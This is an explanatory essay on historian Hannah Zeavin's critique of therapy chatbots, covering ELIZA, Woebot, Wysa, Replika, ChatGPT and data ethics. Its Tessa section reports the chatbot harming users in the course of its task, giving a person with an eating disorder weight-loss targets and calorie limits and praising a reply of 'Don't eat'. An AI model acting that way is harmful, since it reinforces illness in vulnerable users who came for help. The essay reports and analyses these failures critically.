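# Hannah Zeavin's critique of mental-health chatbots

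## Who Hannah Zeavin is and which chatbots are at issue

Hannah Zeavin is a historian of psychoanalysis, psychiatry and media at the University of California, Berkeley, and a critic of attempts to automate psychotherapy. Zeavin argues that talking to a machine is a poor substitute for care, that automated services can harm people in distress and exploit what they disclose, and that the companies behind them promise more benefit and wider access than they deliver. The argument grew out of a history of teletherapy, which is therapy conducted at a distance by letter, telephone, text or video.

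Chatbots, programs that converse with users, are a recent part of that history. The ones at issue are Woebot and Wysa, which their makers built as mental-health tools; Replika, which its maker sells as a companion; and general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which many people now talk to about their problems.

### Zeavin's work and the sources of the critique

The New York Review of Books lists Zeavin as an assistant professor of the history of science, the author of *The Distance Cure* (2021) and *Mother Media* (2025), a history of parenting and technology, and the founding editor of *Parapraxis*, a magazine of psychoanalysis. In a 2021 interview with Emaline Friedman for Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, Zeavin described a doctorate in media studies from New York University and editorial jobs at two psychoanalytic journals. Zeavin had also volunteered on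 a crisis hotline in the San Francisco Bay Area, on and off for about six years. In *Beware The Robo-Therapist*, an episode of the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* (Bender and Hanna, 2023), Zeavin later said that it was a rape crisis line and that volunteers trained for four months before they could answer a call. So the human alternative that Zeavin has in mind is often a trained volunteer on a free phone line, and only sometimes a psychoanalyst.

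Zeavin's main text is the book *The Distance Cure* (2021), which redefines therapy as a relation among the therapist, the patient and the communication technology they use. On this account, even two people in an office communicate through a medium, if only speech. The Nation's review of the book, *The Long, Tangled History of Teletherapy*, describes a history that runs from Freud's analyses by letter to call-in radio and suicide hotlines. Zeavin defends much of this history. "Distance is not the opposite of presence; absence is," Zeavin told Friedman in an interview, showing impatience throughout with people who assume that remote care must be worse. Zeavin therefore can't object to chatbots just because patients use them through a screen, and needs to show that something goes wrong when there is no person at the other end.

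A chapter on computer therapy addresses that problem. It goes back to ELIZA, a conversation program from the 1960s, and offers the term "auto-intimacy" for a relationship with oneself through a machine. History News Network's *Intimacy at a Distance*, another review, opens with a later program, *Overcoming Depression*, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby released for home computers in 1991. Colby hoped it would ease the load on an overstretched psychiatric system. Companies have promoted chatbots in much the same way since 2017.

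The other sources are shorter and only partly about chatbots:

- Dissent's *Therapy With a Human Face*, an essay by Zeavin, is about the people who do the work. It ties therapy's low standing and its scarcity to the fact that therapy became women's work.
- The 2021 interview names Talkspace, an app that connects patients with human therapists, and no chatbot. Zeavin's complaints there concern working conditions, missing oversight and the word "access". Zeavin also speaks well of an app that the artist Rashaad Newsome was developing for Black communities facing police violence, so the hostility does not extend to all software.
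- The June 2023 podcast episode deals with Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders; Koko, a peer-support service that used a language model to draft messages; and Crisis Text Line, a hotline that shared data with a company.
- In March 2025 Ticong (2025), in *Talking to AI ‘Is Not Therapy,’ Mental Health Scholar Warns*, repeated a comment that Zeavin had given to the Washington Post. People can feel better after writing a diary, talking aloud to themselves or "texting with a machine", Zeavin said, and added: "That is not therapy." The quotation names no product.

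Zeavin does not name Woebot, Wysa or Replika in the interview, the podcast episode or the newspaper comment, and Zeavin's direct verdict on any of them is hard to find. Applying the critique to them therefore means inferring from what Zeavin says about other services and about machines in general. The inference holds only where the products share the feature that Zeavin objects to.

### How the chatbots differ

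Woebot, the clearest case, is a chatbot that appeared on Facebook Messenger in 2017. The psychologist Alison Darcy founded the company behind it, Woebot Health. Its content came from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured and usually short treatment that teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. A CBT therapist might ask a patient to write down a distressing thought ("I failed the exam, I fail at everything"), look for the error in it, and replace the thought with a more accurate one. The theory is that thoughts affect mood and behaviour, so correcting a thought helps with both.

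An exercise like that is easy to turn into software because its steps are fixed. When a writer for the New Statesman (2021) brought Woebot a worry, the program went down a list of common distortions, such as black-and-white thinking and assuming a never-ending pattern of defeat, to check whether the worry contained any of them. The writer came away feeling no worse, but not much better.

Woebot was a scripted chatbot, meaning that it chose its replies from text written in advance. Woebot Health (2024) told clinicians that the product combined natural language processing with "a structured rule-based approach as opposed to Generative AI". The software sorted what the user typed into categories, and a rule then picked the next piece of text. Often the user tapped a ready-made answer instead of typing. An early review by Lifehacker Australia compared the chats to menu prompts, with answers such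 as "OK" and "woo".

A generative chatbot composes each answer from the conversation so far rather than choosing from a stock of replies. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next. Its developers can steer the answers through training and standing instructions, but they do not write them.

Brown (2021) opened a New York Times feature with an exchange that shows how the scripted kind works. Woebot first asked the user to confirm a relationship problem, and the user did. It then said the good news was that it had skills to teach, and the bad news was that the user must "accept 100% of the responsibility for changing the relationship". When the user asked why, Woebot answered that people control only their own part. The user's four short prompts contained no facts about the relationship, and the script did not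 need any to reply.

In an invented case, the same user tells ChatGPT that a partner has gone quiet since losing a job and that every talk about money ends in an argument. A typical reply would mention the lost job, suggest that the silence might come from shame rather than indifference, and include a question about how the last argument began. This is closer to what a friend would say, but it is also a guess about the partner's state of mind based on one sentence, and no clinician read it before the user did.

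Wysa, a chatbot with a cartoon penguin, is mostly scripted. It draws on CBT, meditation, breathing exercises and other techniques. Kleeman (2023) reported in *Does AI know you better than you know yourself?* that it had won contracts with 17 NHS England services within 18 months, 12 for adults and five for children and young people. NHS patients filled in their forms through Wysa and could then use its self-help modules and chatbot at any hour. Ross O'Brien, Wysa's UK managing director, told Kleeman that its clinical conversations were "pre-scripted, auditable and trackable", and that this was why Wysa would not go wrong as Tessa had. When Kleeman tried the chatbot, its reply "I hear you, tell me more" soon became tiresome.

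O'Brien also kept saying "patients" during that conversation and correcting himself to "users", because Wysa had no licence to treat anyone. Two years earlier, discussing Talkspace, Zeavin had told Friedman that "worried" was too soft a word for her reaction to the slippage from "patient" to "user". Her complaint also applies to Wysa, though O'Brien has the fair answer that a company that isn't licensed to treat people would mislead them by calling them patients. Zeavin made a stronger point in the Friedman interview about the consequences of the softer vocabulary. A firm that offers wellness, companionship or coaching may do good or harm, but regulators do not hold it to the rules for therapy.

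That point bears most directly on Replika, a companion chatbot, which its maker sells as a friend or partner and not as treatment. "Companion" describes what the product is for, while "scripted" and "generative" describe how it produces its replies, and Replika is largely generative. The Week's *Your therapist, the chatbot* lists Replika and Character.AI, another companion platform, among the places where people look for comfort outside apps presented as mental-health tools. A product's label is a poor guide to how people use it. Vecchione (2025), in *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?*, found people using both Replika and ChatGPT in ways that resemble therapy. They confide secrets and ask for advice, and some call the chatbot better than their therapist.

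### What has become of them

Woebot no longer exists as a consumer app. In April 2025, HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported the company's email announcing that it would retire the app on 30 June. Users had until that date to download their conversations, and the company promised to anonymise all account data after 31 July. By the company's count, Woebot had reached 1.5 million people.

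Darcy explained the closure to Aguilar (2025) in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, a newsletter from the health news site STAT. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, requires evidence before a company can market a product as a treatment, and Darcy said that meeting those requirements was too expensive and too difficult. This was already true of the scripted product, and adding generative AI made it harder because the FDA had not told developers how to test and validate products that run on language models. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, by Campellone, Flom and colleagues, describes an exploratory randomised trial of a generative program by Woebot Health's own staff. After the closure, a team of nine stayed on to build a new product that would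 fall outside FDA regulation.

This is Darcy's account of her own decision as founder, and a company with a more profitable app might have paid to meet the regulator's requirements. Still, her reasons are specific, and she does not blame the quality of the scripts or a lack of user interest.

Wysa has stayed in business by selling to institutions. A company announcement on Business Wire in September 2025 listed NHS Talking Therapies, Singapore's health ministry and the insurer Vitality among its clients. It also reported that Wysa was acquiring Kins, its second purchase of the year after April Health, a firm that brings behavioural care into doctors' surgeries. *Building a consumer health brand?*, a profile by the public relations firm Bridgehead Communications, notes that the consumer chatbot remains free while tools for the NHS and other providers now drive much of the growth. The science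 is unsettled, and a small trial published in March 2026 found no evidence that Wysa treats depression. The company is publicly wary of generative AI, telling prospective clients that the technology has made a mental-health chatbot simple to build but has not made one safe to run at scale. That view is reasonable, but it also helps Wysa sell its scripted product.

Replika was still in use in August 2025, when Vecchione wrote about it. ChatGPT now has more users than any of them. Tom Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* that, according to OpenAI engineers, 5% to 10% of ChatGPT's users relied on it for mental health support. ChatGPT had about 800 million users at the time, so that would be 40 to 80 million people. The figure is second-hand and "rely on" is vague, but even a tenth of the lower number is more people than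 Woebot ever reached.

### Why a critique of scripts now has to face generated replies

When Zeavin published *The Distance Cure* in 2021, therapy chatbots were usually scripted. By the time of the 2023 podcast, generative AI had entered the discussion, since Koko had used a language model and Tessa's maker had added generative elements to a scripted program. But Zeavin developed her critique around older programs, and the change in technology affects some parts of it more than others.

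Part of the case against automated care is weaker for ChatGPT than for Woebot. Lilly Payne, a former Woebot user, told KQED that the program "was very much just guiding me through a script" and that there was "no real back-and-forth". That complaint is harder to make about ChatGPT, which can follow a long and untidy story and answer its details. The worry about bad advice is stronger, because ChatGPT lacks the safeguard that Woebot and Wysa advertised, which was that clinicians checked the text beforehand. Zeavin's remark about texting with a machine does not depend on the technology, since if no machine can do what a therapist does, a more fluent one cannot either. But if fluency turns out to matter to patients, the remark needs a better defence than it did in 2021.

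Regulators have not kept up with how people use chatbots. Woebot, whose every line was written in advance, gave up on meeting the FDA's requirements. OpenAI did not have to meet them before people began using ChatGPT as a treatment, because it does not market ChatGPT as one. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association made the same distinction for Scientific American, between chatbots built and marketed for emotional support and general ones designed for other purposes.

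Research has lagged too. Most of the chatbots researchers have studied deliver scripted CBT, according to *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, a comparative review. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes Therabot, which a centre at Dartmouth College built specifically for mental health, as the first generative chatbot of its kind to show clinical results in a published trial. Because Woebot is scripted and ChatGPT is generative, a trial of Woebot is weak evidence about ChatGPT, whatever its result.

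## Why Zeavin thinks automated care is thin

### Therapy by post and by telephone

Zeavin's case against chatbots starts with a defence of therapy by letter. Sigmund Freud treated a five-year-old boy who had become afraid of horses, whom he called Little Hans, almost entirely by post. The boy's father sent Freud written reports of what Hans said, and Freud replied with advice and questions for the father to ask. Zeavin told the researcher Charlie Williams that distance has been part of psychotherapy ever since Freud stopped laying hands on patients under hypnosis. The distance varies in how visible it is and in what patients and therapists make of it.

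Freud began analyzing himself in 1897 and described the analysis in letters to a colleague, Wilhelm Fliess. Zeavin argues that the letters were themselves the analysis, with Fliess in the therapist's place, whereas most scholars treat them as a report on work Freud did alone. Bookforum's *The Interpretation of Screens*, a review of *The Distance Cure*, calls Zeavin's argument an intriguing revision that only a closer reading of the surviving letters could confirm. The argument matters for chatbots because, if Zeavin is right, even Freud's famous self-analysis required another person to write to.

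In other cases the distance itself helped. When suicide hotlines began in the 1950s, attempted suicide was a crime in Britain and, by Zeavin's account, in most of the United States. Callers wanted to talk about things they couldn't tell anyone they knew, and a stranger on the telephone was far enough away to feel safe. Zeavin also told Williams about a patient of an online clinic in the 1990s who came to the office at the therapist's urging after years of typed sessions. The patient could not do the work of therapy face to face, and the two went straight back to typing.

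Here Zeavin differs from critics who defend only in-person therapy. The best known is Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who argues that people lost something essential when conversation moved onto machines. The Nation reads *The Distance Cure* as an answer to Turkle, although Zeavin does not name her. But both criticised automated therapy in Brown's New York Times feature on Woebot. Turkle said there that a therapist must have lived and must be able to feel for a patient's pain, and that a Woebot user has bonded with "something that doesn't know it is bonding with you". Turkle's wider argument also gives reason to distrust video sessions with a human therapist, which Zeavin has no such reason to distrust.

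A person at the other end does not guarantee good care. The Nation cites a 1963 paper showing that Hans's father told the boy what to say, which Freud then took as evidence for his theories. Talkspace's therapists are human too, yet the app referred out any patient who mentioned suicidal thoughts, domestic violence or sexual assault, according to Ellcessor's *Book Review* of *The Distance Cure*, which draws on Zeavin's own trial of the app. So the claim about chatbots has to be that a second person is necessary for therapy but not sufficient.

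### What is left when nobody answers

A letter or telephone call involves another person, even if that person is a volunteer whom the caller will never reach again. A chatbot keeps the medium but removes the other person. Zeavin calls what remains auto-intimacy, which the book describes as a "closed circuit of self-communication" (quoted by Ellcessor). People use an object, such as a notebook or a program, to address themselves. Examples in The Nation range from diaries to mood-tracking apps. By this definition, a chatbot belongs with the diary, although it looks like a text message to a friend.

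Radio is harder to classify. During the Second World War the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott gave broadcasts for mothers raising children alone because of the war, and Zeavin counts such programmes as "mass intimacy". Winnicott could not hear the mothers, but he had thought about their situation, just as the clinicians who wrote Woebot's replies had thought about their users' situation. A scripted chatbot is therefore a little more than a closed circuit, since its user receives advice that a person wrote. But as with the diary, nobody takes in what the particular user has said.

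Zeavin grants that auto-intimacy can help. According to Ellcessor, Zeavin accepts that written and automated exercises give people some distance from their troubles and a direction to work in. Sometimes the exercises are more pleasant and even more successful without a therapist, because users can imagine that they are truly anonymous.

Eli Spector's month with Woebot, which Brown describes, fits that account. Spector was 24, lonely and bored in a laboratory job, and reluctant to expose his feelings to a stranger. He found the advice generic and sometimes silly. When he typed that his boss did not appreciate his work, the reply included a question about whether this happened more in the morning or at night. But typing out his problems helped, and so did tracking his mood, which showed him how depressed he was. He deleted the app and found a human therapist.

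Zeavin thinks that kind of self-discovery falls short of treatment. "We are an extraordinarily confessing animal; we will confess to a bot," she told Brown, then questioned whether confession amounts to mental health care. She called automated therapy a "fantasy", more concerned with accessibility and fun than with helping people get better in the long run. Brown's article is about Woebot, so these remarks are the closest it comes to her judgment of that product, but the words Brown quotes are about automated therapy in general.

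Zeavin finds automated care thin partly because of how she understands therapy. She described therapy to Williams as an "as-if" relationship, in which patients replay earlier relationships and, with luck, work through them. For example, a patient might treat the therapist as a disapproving parent. The therapist can notice this, decline to act the part, and help the patient see the pattern. A user can treat a chatbot the same way, but nobody is there to recognise the role or decide how to respond.

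This reason carries more weight in psychoanalysis than in CBT, which patients could partly learn from a book. Zeavin gives a historical answer. According to The Nation, she connects the first programs for correcting patients' thoughts with the rise of cognitive science in the 1970s, which displaced psychoanalysis partly because it suited computers. If so, therapy looks easy to automate because the profession had already favoured the parts a computer could handle. That may explain how CBT became dominant, but it does not show that CBT without a therapist fails. As Bookforum's reviewer points out, Zeavin never quite asks what presence has to do with healing.

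### ELIZA and the quarrel over computer treatment

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966 to study how a computer might handle ordinary language, not to treat anyone. He gave the program a script called DOCTOR, which imitated a psychiatric interview, because a psychiatrist can keep a conversation going without knowing anything about its subject. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the remark has a purpose.

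ELIZA searched each sentence for a keyword and applied a rule tied to it. In a sample conversation Weizenbaum gives in *Talking Cure*, the user typed, "You don't argue with me." ELIZA swapped the pronouns, put a few words in front, and printed, "Why do you think I don't argue with you". When the user then typed, "You are afraid of me," ELIZA printed, "Does it please you to believe I am afraid of you".

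When the user typed that their father was afraid of everybody, ELIZA printed a stock question about what else came to mind when they thought of him. The user answered "Bullies". The script had no rule for that word, so ELIZA reused something the user had typed earlier and printed a question about whether this was connected with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here".

ELIZA produced that last reply from a stored sentence when it ran out of keywords. The reply reads as if the program had noticed a likeness between the boyfriend and the bullies, but every fact in the conversation, and the connection between them, came from the user. This makes ELIZA a very pure case of a closed circuit. *Inventing ELIZA* (Berry, Ciston and colleagues, 2025) describes a sophisticated platform rather than the simple pattern-matcher of popular accounts, but that sophistication does not mean ELIZA was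 listening.

The people around Weizenbaum took to ELIZA in a way that alarmed him. His secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could use it in private. When he suggested saving everyone's conversations overnight, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that even brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", and spent much of the rest of his life arguing against using computers for work that calls for compassion.

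Kenneth Colby, a psychoanalyst who had turned to computer science, drew the opposite lesson. Slater points out in *Chatbots* that Colby's work was published several years before Weizenbaum's and influenced ELIZA. The two men had become friends in California. According to the design podcast 99% Invisible, Colby had worked in a large state hospital where a patient was lucky to see a therapist once a month. A program looked good by comparison, and Colby began to promote ELIZA as a possible treatment. Weizenbaum thought the idea of replacing a therapist with a computer "perverse". Their disagreement has lasted because Colby was right that his patients lacked care, and Weizenbaum was right that ELIZA would not have understood anything they typed.

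Colby's own program, SHRINK, was supposed to speed up hospital intake. Its users often lost their tempers. One typed "I hate you, you stupid machine" and got the reply "What don't you like about me". Colby was puzzled that almost everyone ended up annoyed. Decades later, after the National Institute of Mental Health stopped funding his depression software, he predicted that companies would pay for such work once they saw "how much money can be made from conversing computers".

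As The Nation reports it, Zeavin's reading of this history is based on the contrast between ELIZA's delighted users and SHRINK's furious ones. Some kinds of auto-intimacy lend themselves more than others to the idea that patients should fix themselves. The contrast makes sense if people enjoy hearing their own words come back when they expect nothing more, and resent it when they came for help. Zeavin can also drop Weizenbaum's claim that ELIZA's users were deluded, since people can enjoy using a program, as they might enjoy keeping a diary, without thinking that it is listening.

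### Women's work

Zeavin connects the wish to do without therapists to their gender. She told Friedman that during the twentieth century women increasingly became therapists and psychoanalysts, while technological work became men's work. In Dissent she traces both therapy's low standing and its scarcity to this change. If hospitals and insurers will not pay properly for listening, fewer people can afford to do it for patients of modest means. Managers who think women listen naturally may also find it easy to believe that a script could do it.

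On the podcast with Bender and Hanna, Zeavin applied this to Tessa, the chatbot that replaced the staff and volunteers of an eating-disorder helpline. She said that volunteers and bots were both mid-century ideas for how to "batch process patients" cheaply, and that nearly every therapy bot is "feminized". Bender had noticed one of Tessa's creators say that the team "wrote her" to attempt empathy, but that "it" was not a human. Zeavin took the change of pronoun as a sign that the makers want the public to think of the program as a person but cannot quite do so themselves.

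The claim about names and pronouns is too broad, because Woebot is an exception. Its script described it as neither "a Sir nor a Madam", according to Fashion Magazine, but the magazine's writer called it "him", and Darcy, its founder, spoke to 99% Invisible of "his first day of launch". The argument about labour does not depend on that claim, because a male robot can also replace an underpaid woman. But the labour argument only explains why organisations might settle for thin care, and showing that the care is thin requires other evidence.

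### What users report

*The Distance Cure* includes little testimony from the people who used these services. MindSite News' *Can Virtual Therapy Meet Our Need for Intimacy?* (2022) laments the lack of such accounts, including whether callers found relief, but acknowledges that archives hold few individual cases and that historians are limited in how they can use them. Researchers have since asked chatbot users directly about their experiences, and some of the answers are hard to reconcile with Zeavin's critique.

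*Beyond humanism* (2024), a paper in *Frontiers in Psychology*, rejects the view that people who bond with chatbots are confused. Most companion and mental-health chatbots advertise that they are artificial, and Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program. The paper draws on Donna Haraway, a theorist who writes about people and their animals, for the idea that something can play an active part in a relationship without being human. It discusses the case of Julie, who turned to a chatbot called Navi during a mental health crisis. The paper argues that someone who starts by assuming Julie was mistaken will miss any "pleasure, play, or even healing" in what happened.

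This weakens Weizenbaum's argument more than Zeavin's, which works even if every user knows the truth. But it does make the phrase "closed circuit" harder to defend. ELIZA added almost nothing to what its users typed. A generative chatbot can suggest a thought that the user has never had, such as that a partner's silence comes from shame, and the thought may be a good one. Zeavin can still point out that nobody meant it or will ever wonder how the user took it. But a conversation that brings in new ideas is more than self-communication, and auto-intimacy describes ChatGPT less exactly than it described ELIZA.

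Interviews by Vecchione and colleagues for Data & Society, a research institute, support Zeavin's description of automated care but challenge her low opinion of it. Many participants described chatbots less as companions than as spaces where they could unload without shame or fear of judgment. One did not want to be "the friend who's always complaining". Another compared using a chatbot to shining a flashlight on one's feelings, and therapy to turning on all the lights. Vecchione calls this "auto-intimacy", without mentioning Zeavin, and uses the term for something people value, a way to understand themselves without exposing themselves to another person.

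The hotline callers in Zeavin's history also needed protection from being seen, which helps to explain the appeal. But a caller who admitted something shameful learned that a stranger could hear it and stay on the line, which someone who tells only a chatbot never learns. The chatbot may still be the better choice for a person who would otherwise tell nobody. These early findings come from people who had chosen to use a chatbot, and they show why users return but not whether they get better.

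### Whether an alliance score answers the objection

The most direct challenge comes from studies of the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals and on the tasks for reaching them. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. One digital version has two items each on tasks, goals and the bond, which users rate from one to seven. The alliance has a dependable but modest link to recovery. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, cite an analysis of nearly 300 studies of psychotherapy that found a correlation of 0.278 between the quality of the alliance and the success of treatment. The alliance therefore accounts for roughly 8% (0.278 squared) of the variation in how patients fare.

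Chatbots score well on such measures. Researchers with ties to Wysa reported that about 1,200 of its users had formed a therapeutic alliance within five days. In a far larger Woebot study that Brown describes, 36,000 users responded to statements such as "I believe Woebot likes me" and "Woebot and I respect each other". The researchers, who all had financial ties to the company, concluded that a significant share of users perceived a working alliance. These ties are a reason for caution about how both studies framed their questions and results. The Wysa figure also reflects an early impression, since five days is less than the gap between two weekly appointments.

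Xu and colleagues, at universities in Auckland and Singapore, had 26 adults use Woebot and Wysa for four weeks, and collected weekly surveys, screenshots and interviews. Eighteen reported a bond with at least one of the chatbots, counting "light" bonds, which were tentative or partial. People with low and high well-being both formed bonds. Bonding depended largely on fit, such as whether a participant preferred to lead the conversation or follow, and whether the advice seemed useful. The researchers avoided the standard questionnaires because these may not capture how people relate to an automated program with little memory. Their result makes it hard to dismiss the bonds as an invention of company research.

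Zeavin assumes that people grow attached to machines in her remark about confessing to a bot. She objects that nobody is attached in return, and a questionnaire that only the user fills in cannot show whether anyone is. "I believe Woebot likes me" may accurately report a user's belief, but the belief is false because Woebot was not capable of liking anyone. Brown similarly notes that the Woebot study measured whether users perceived an alliance, not whether one existed.

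Defenders of chatbots can reasonably reply that questionnaires about human therapists often record only the patient's view too, and a patient can be wrong about whether the therapist likes them. If believing in the bond is what helps people recover, it may not matter that only one side feels it. Zeavin would then be right that a chatbot feels no bond but wrong about how much this harms the user. To settle the question, researchers would need to find out whether a user's rating of a chatbot predicts recovery as well as a patient's rating of a therapist does. Xu and colleagues describe the research on that as limited.

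## Harm to vulnerable users and the use of their data

### Tessa and the eating-disorder helpline

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, ran a helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. Five or six paid staff ran it with up to 165 volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, the staff formally notified NEDA on 27 March 2023 that they had voted to unionise. Four days later the chair of the board told them that NEDA would wind down the helpline and move to a chatbot called Tessa around 1 June.

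NEDA denied that the union had anything to do with it. Contacts had more than doubled during the pandemic, and many now came from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse, whom the helpline was never meant to serve. Staff could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and a reply could take 6 to 11 days. Managers also worried about legal liability. But Harper (2023), in *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do*, published a union statement alleging months of retaliation after staff petitioned for safer working conditions the previous September. The union argued that NEDA could have paid for training and adequate staffing but had bought a chatbot instead.

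Neither account explains how Tessa could have taken the helpline's calls, though the backlog was real and the four days look bad. Tessa was a scripted chatbot that led users through a course on body image, which lasted several weeks and drew on CBT. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist whose team built it with NEDA's money, said it was not a "listening ear". In a small trial, college students who used Tessa had larger reductions in their worries about weight and shape than a control group, three and six months later. Bender and Hanna pointed out on their podcast with Zeavin that the control group was on a waitlist and got nothing in the meantime, so the trial did not compare Tessa with the volunteers NEDA was replacing.

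Fitzsimmons-Craft's team also published examples of the script going wrong. In one, Tessa prompted a user to name a small healthy eating goal, the user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa praised the user's hard work. Wysa's UK director said his product would not fail as Tessa had because its conversations were pre-scripted. This example weakens that reassurance, since clinicians can approve every line of a script without knowing who will receive it.

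Tessa's best-known failure came in late May 2023, when Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked the chatbot how it supported people like her. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa's replies soon included a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit, much like the advice Weight Watchers gave Maxwell when she was ten. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots. The helpline's workers say it closed on 1 June, so NEDA's callers lost both services within three days.

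Michiel Rauws, founder of Cass, the company that operated Tessa for NEDA, said that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Users could then get answers that no clinician had written. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would have refused. An earlier complaint, from October 2022, concerned advice to swap crisps for "healthy" snacks. Rauws attributed that advice to the original script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it.

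Zeavin called Tessa "a horrible misstep of replacement". Speaking on 8 June, she did not know whether the program contained a language model, but she suspected from its replies that it did. Rauws's account suggests that she was right. She said such models have a "bad free associative logic" that moves from bodies to weight to weight loss because the internet makes the same associations. She found it horrible that someone could go to Tessa for help with an illness and have the program confirm the illness. Tessa also suggested measuring body fat with calipers, which Zeavin said "made my heart stop".

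### Data ethics and clinical ethics

Zeavin sees a pattern in such projects, in which people set out to automate mental health care and then behave as if "only data ethics" applied to them, when the ethics of psychology and psychiatry require more. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten guidelines and manuals for clinicians. A privacy policy covers only part of what therapists should do: obtain informed consent, explain risks as well as benefits, keep what clients tell them private, and get a client into hospital when necessary.

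Zeavin's first example was Koko, a peer-support service that she said had replaced its volunteers with ChatGPT without telling users. Bender corrected her. The model was GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI system, and it drafted messages that volunteers could edit or send unchanged. By Bender's account, Koko's founder defended the experiment by saying that people had known and consented, but he meant the volunteers. Koko stopped using the drafts, and the experiment caused an outcry when the public learned of it in early 2023.

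The correction matters because a person still stood between the model and the user, but it does not resolve the complaint about consent. Koko's defence concerned the people giving care, whereas in a clinic the consent that counts is the patient's.

Crisis Text Line is a harder case because Zeavin admires what it does. Children can text for help without being overheard, and she said that about half of the service's users were under 18. The organisation also mined its conversations and found, for instance, that messages containing "mg" and "rubber band" were a 99% match for substance abuse. Zeavin found this reductive, though Bender acknowledged that ranking messages by urgency could help decide who gets an answer first.

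Loris was a for-profit spin-off that made customer-service software, and Crisis Text Line gave it anonymised conversations to help build that software. Zeavin says Crisis Text Line "sold" the data, while the Politico headline that the hosts read out uses "shares". The chief executive, Nancy Lublin, had run both organisations at once. The defence was that the conversations were anonymous and that a firewall separated Lublin's two roles. Three days after Politico's report in early 2022, Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote to demand that the sharing stop, and Crisis Text Line ended it.

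Anonymising the conversations addresses whether anybody could identify the texter, but a clinician would also have to ask whether the texter had agreed to this use and stood to gain from it. Zeavin somewhat overstates the contrast, since hospitals share anonymised records for research and few people call that a betrayal. But medical research at least aims to help patients, while making a customer-service bot more polite does not help a suicidal teenager.

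### Feeling anonymous and being recorded

The early hotlines promised more privacy than a support group because nobody could see the caller's face. Zeavin argues that a chatbot seems to offer even more, since there is no human to feel ashamed in front of and "now you can say anything". But the service stores what the user types, and she says this "de-anonymizes" people. That word is too strong for Loris, which received the conversations without names, but it fits a chatbot account better. The Week notes that the law does not protect chat transcripts as it protects a therapist's notes, so a company might have to hand them to the police or to an employer's lawyers.

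Sophie Rottenberg's case shows how much such a record can hold. Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, at 29. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents, best friend and therapist did not know how ill she was. She had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry, and months later her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of their conversations on her laptop. Without them, no one would know how Harry replied. Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, wants companies to preserve such logs so that others can review them when appropriate. That proposal is in tension with Zeavin's concern about privacy, but it is hard to see how anyone could hold a chatbot's maker to account without it.

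### Hotlines that send the police

Zeavin directs some of her harshest criticism at services staffed by people. In *Precisely No*, an episode of Committable, a podcast about involuntary psychiatric treatment, she describes the first suicide hotlines as an alternative to both the police and the psychiatrist. Bernard Mayes, a closeted gay priest, founded one in San Francisco and kept psychiatrists out of it because a gay caller who was forcibly hospitalised could be lobotomised.

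Many hotlines have since changed their approach. Committable's *988* (2022), named after the number that America's national suicide hotline adopted that year, describes "active rescue", in which a counsellor who believes a caller is in immediate danger can send emergency services to the caller's home, even against the caller's wishes. In much of the country that means the police. Zeavin told Bender and Hanna that dropped calls had also brought officers to people's homes, schools and workplaces, and that some of these visits ended in violence or death.

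Zeavin overstated the tracking when she said that 988 locates callers "down to their address level". The Markup described the tracking of 988 calls as a proposal. Trans Lifeline, a hotline that does not call the police on its callers, opposed it. In July 2024, the privacy group EPIC (2024) supported a plan to route 988 calls by location, but only because the FCC had indicated that it understood why pinpointing callers was unsuitable.

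Zeavin's main objection, that police intervention can harm callers, does not depend on the tracking. According to Mad in America, representatives of people who had been through suicidal crises warned the national hotline that police visits put Black and brown callers in particular danger. They added that the possibility of a visit could be enough to deter people from calling. Zeavin also says that many studies have found that police intervention and forced hospitalisation increase suicidality. She named none in the interview, and the effect is hard to isolate because the people whom police take to hospital were often already at higher risk.

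Speaking of Suicide's *Why Do Suicide Hotlines Get So Much Hate?* (2022) defends the hotlines, arguing that a counsellor will probably help and that social media portrays the worst calls as typical of the whole service. Zeavin is not neutral either. She has worked with Trans Lifeline, which helped to fund *The Problem With 988*, a report in which Leigh, Latty and colleagues (2024) thank her by name.

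This sets Zeavin apart from most critics of chatbots, who complain that the programs do too little in an emergency. Clark points out that a chatbot typically cannot alert a parent or the authorities. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care. Zeavin also wants a human, but one who stays on the line and does not send anyone to the caller. By that standard, a chatbot's inability to call the police counts in its favour. ChatGPT does refer American users in crisis to 988.

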